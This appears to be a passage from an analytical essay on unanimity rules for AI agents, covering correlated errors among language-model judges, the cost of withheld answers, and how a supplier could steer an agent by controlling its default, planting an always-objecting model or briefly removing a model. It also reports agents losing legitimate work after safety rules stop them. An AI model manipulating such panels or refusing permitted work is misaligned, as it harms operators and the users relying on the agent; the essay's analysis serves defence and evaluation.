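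Language models trained on similar data may share errors that the range of their forecasts doesn't reveal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It excluded correct answers because accurate models agree on many of those anyway. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if errors were random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

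The pattern persists in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, for 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. To express the loss of information, the paper uses

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

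where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. The three models count as only 1.4 independent judges. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models count as about 1.6.

Buying models from different companies may not help. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers were about as correlated as three Gemini models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

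For an agent that requires unanimity, the important number is how often every model is wrong at once. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derives it from a model in which some questions are harder than others for everyone. If each of M models has accuracy a, the probability that all are wrong is the product, for j from 0 to M − 1, of

((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), where k = 1/ρ − 1

The table applies this formula to yes-or-no questions that each model gets right 90% of the time. Such questions have only one wrong answer, so models that are all wrong also agree.

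| Error correlation | Three models all wrong | Ten models all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.04% |
| 0.56 | 4.5% | 1.9% |

With the correlation found among the three leading models, unanimous errors are 45 times as common as they would be if the models erred independently. Adding seven similar models reduces unanimous errors by only about half.

The best reply is that models' wrong answers often differ when a question has many possible answers. Liu had Qwen, DeepSeek, Claude and Kimi models answer the same questions. All four gave the same wrong answer on only 0.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, but on 14.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge.

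Unanimity can also use a correct minority opinion that a majority vote would discard. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper concludes that consensus doesn't make answers more reliable. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. Requiring unanimity would have withheld the majority's other wrong answers, though also many right ones.

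This protection is weaker if the "panel" is one model sampled repeatedly. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, drew eight answers per medical question from a single model. All eight agreed on the first attempt on 746 questions, and they were wrong on 100 of them. The researchers then had the system search for evidence against each unanimous answer and try again. Across their tests, this changed 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones, so the check helped but left most of the shared errors in place.

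An engineer can also select models whose errors differ. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) recommends considering correlations between models as well as their accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the smaller models were right only about two thirds of the time. The other models can outvote them under majority voting, but if changes required unanimity, the smaller models' mistaken objections would block many good ones.

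These studies tested whether models answer questions correctly. An agent that follows Bewley's rule needs to know whether a change beats its default, and models that make the same error about both may still rank them correctly. An engineer therefore needs to measure how correlated the models' errors are in that comparison, using changes whose results she already knows.

### How much does the agent refuse to do?

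Requiring agreement reduces errors but also makes the agent give up correct decisions, as Liu's four-model panel illustrates. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the accuracy of the answers that the panel would have given by its usual vote but withheld when unanimity was required.

| Test | Accuracy if it always answers | Share answered when all four agree | Accuracy of those answers | Accuracy of withheld answers |
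|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 73% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 52% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 31% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 23% |

On MATH-500, the panel withholds 15% of its answers when all four models must agree, and almost three quarters of the withheld answers are right. If a withheld answer scores 0, withholding them is worthwhile only when a wrong answer loses at least 2.8 times as much as a right one gains. Accepting agreement among three of the four models raises the share answered to 94.2% and lowers accuracy only to 98.5%. On GPQA, the panel leaves 87% of the questions to someone else when it requires unanimity, and almost a quarter of the answers it does give are still wrong.

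Wang and colleagues set their threshold with a statistical test on questions with known answers. If their system answered every medical question on which its samples agreed at once, its error rate would be 13.4%. It answers about 55% of them, with an error rate of 9.0%. The method only guarantees, with a stated level of confidence, that the error rate stays below 15%, and answering all of these questions would also have met that limit.

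Refusals can also interrupt harmless work. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested learned safety rules on a coding agent in 300 runs. Reviewers counted 129 safety gains, but 55 runs lost legitimate work. The main remaining problem was that the agent gave up after a rule stopped it. These rules do not use unanimity, but an agent that requires unanimity also needs a way to continue safely after a refusal.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which examines consumer credit and predictions of reoffending under UK law, argues that withholding uncertain predictions can disproportionately burden protected groups. It argues instead for "selective friction", in which the human decision maker still sees the prediction, with a warning that it is uncertain. Whether people override flagged predictions equally often for different groups remains to be tested.

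Defenders of cautious agents reply that an agent's refusal to act on its own can be useful. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a robot that learns what a person wants from her choices and can act, do nothing or defer to her. They prove that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot stays under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utilities. They also show that forcing her to choose between options she cannot compare makes her look irrational, because she may choose differently next time, and this gives the robot less reason to defer to her. Their argument supports leaving some options unranked and asking for help, but it concerns uncertainty about tastes and does not show that a large set of forecasting models is useful.

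Another reply is that an agent with incomplete preferences need not miss any sure gains. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes that the agent choose, from the plans it currently finds acceptable, one that none of the others previously dominated. The post proves that an agent that uses this rule and reasons backwards from the end never accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain. This solves the problem of the paired bets for an agent that can plan ahead, but the agent can still miss gains that are only likely, as it does when it withholds answers in the table. To judge those losses, an engineer has to know what happens when the agent keeps its default, which question-answering tests do not measure.

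### Who can steer the agent?

A supplier that sets a purchasing agent's default can choose its own products. The agent will then keep buying them unless every model favours a competitor. The supplier can make switching harder by adding a model that always predicts trouble after a switch. The engineer can look for this by removing each model in turn, and by running the agent with several defaults, to see which decisions change.

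Brief control of the model set can have a lasting effect on the agent's policy. Suppose a switch to a new policy is worth 2, 1 and −4 under three models. The agent does not switch, because the switch is a loss under the third model. If someone removes that model for a day, the agent switches, and the new policy becomes its default. When the model returns, switching back is worth −2, −1 and 4, so the agent keeps the new policy. The engineer therefore has to record changes to the model set, and after an unauthorised change she has to restore the old default as well as the missing model.

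*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes writing the default into a contract before the agent acts. The default is the available action that serves the same purpose while committing the agent to the least in the outside world. The operator cannot switch to a more convenient default after seeing what the agent's action will cost, but whoever drafts the contract can still influence what the default is.

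The best defence of unanimity on this point is that adding a model, like adding an expert, can block a change but never cause one, so an attacker gains nothing by adding copies of a favourable model. This defence fails if the attacker also controls the default, because they can then get what they want by blocking every alternative.

An agent can limit a hostile model's power by ignoring a limited number of objections, as in Kalai and colleagues' consensus sampling, but it then also ignores a correct objection from a single model. In the Colombian law test, at least one model had the right answer on 14% of questions where the majority did not.

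Kalai and colleagues' image experiment used a hostile source that tried to get a harmful output released. Engineers also need to test an agent that has a default against a single hostile model that only raises objections, to measure how many useful changes it can block before anyone notices.
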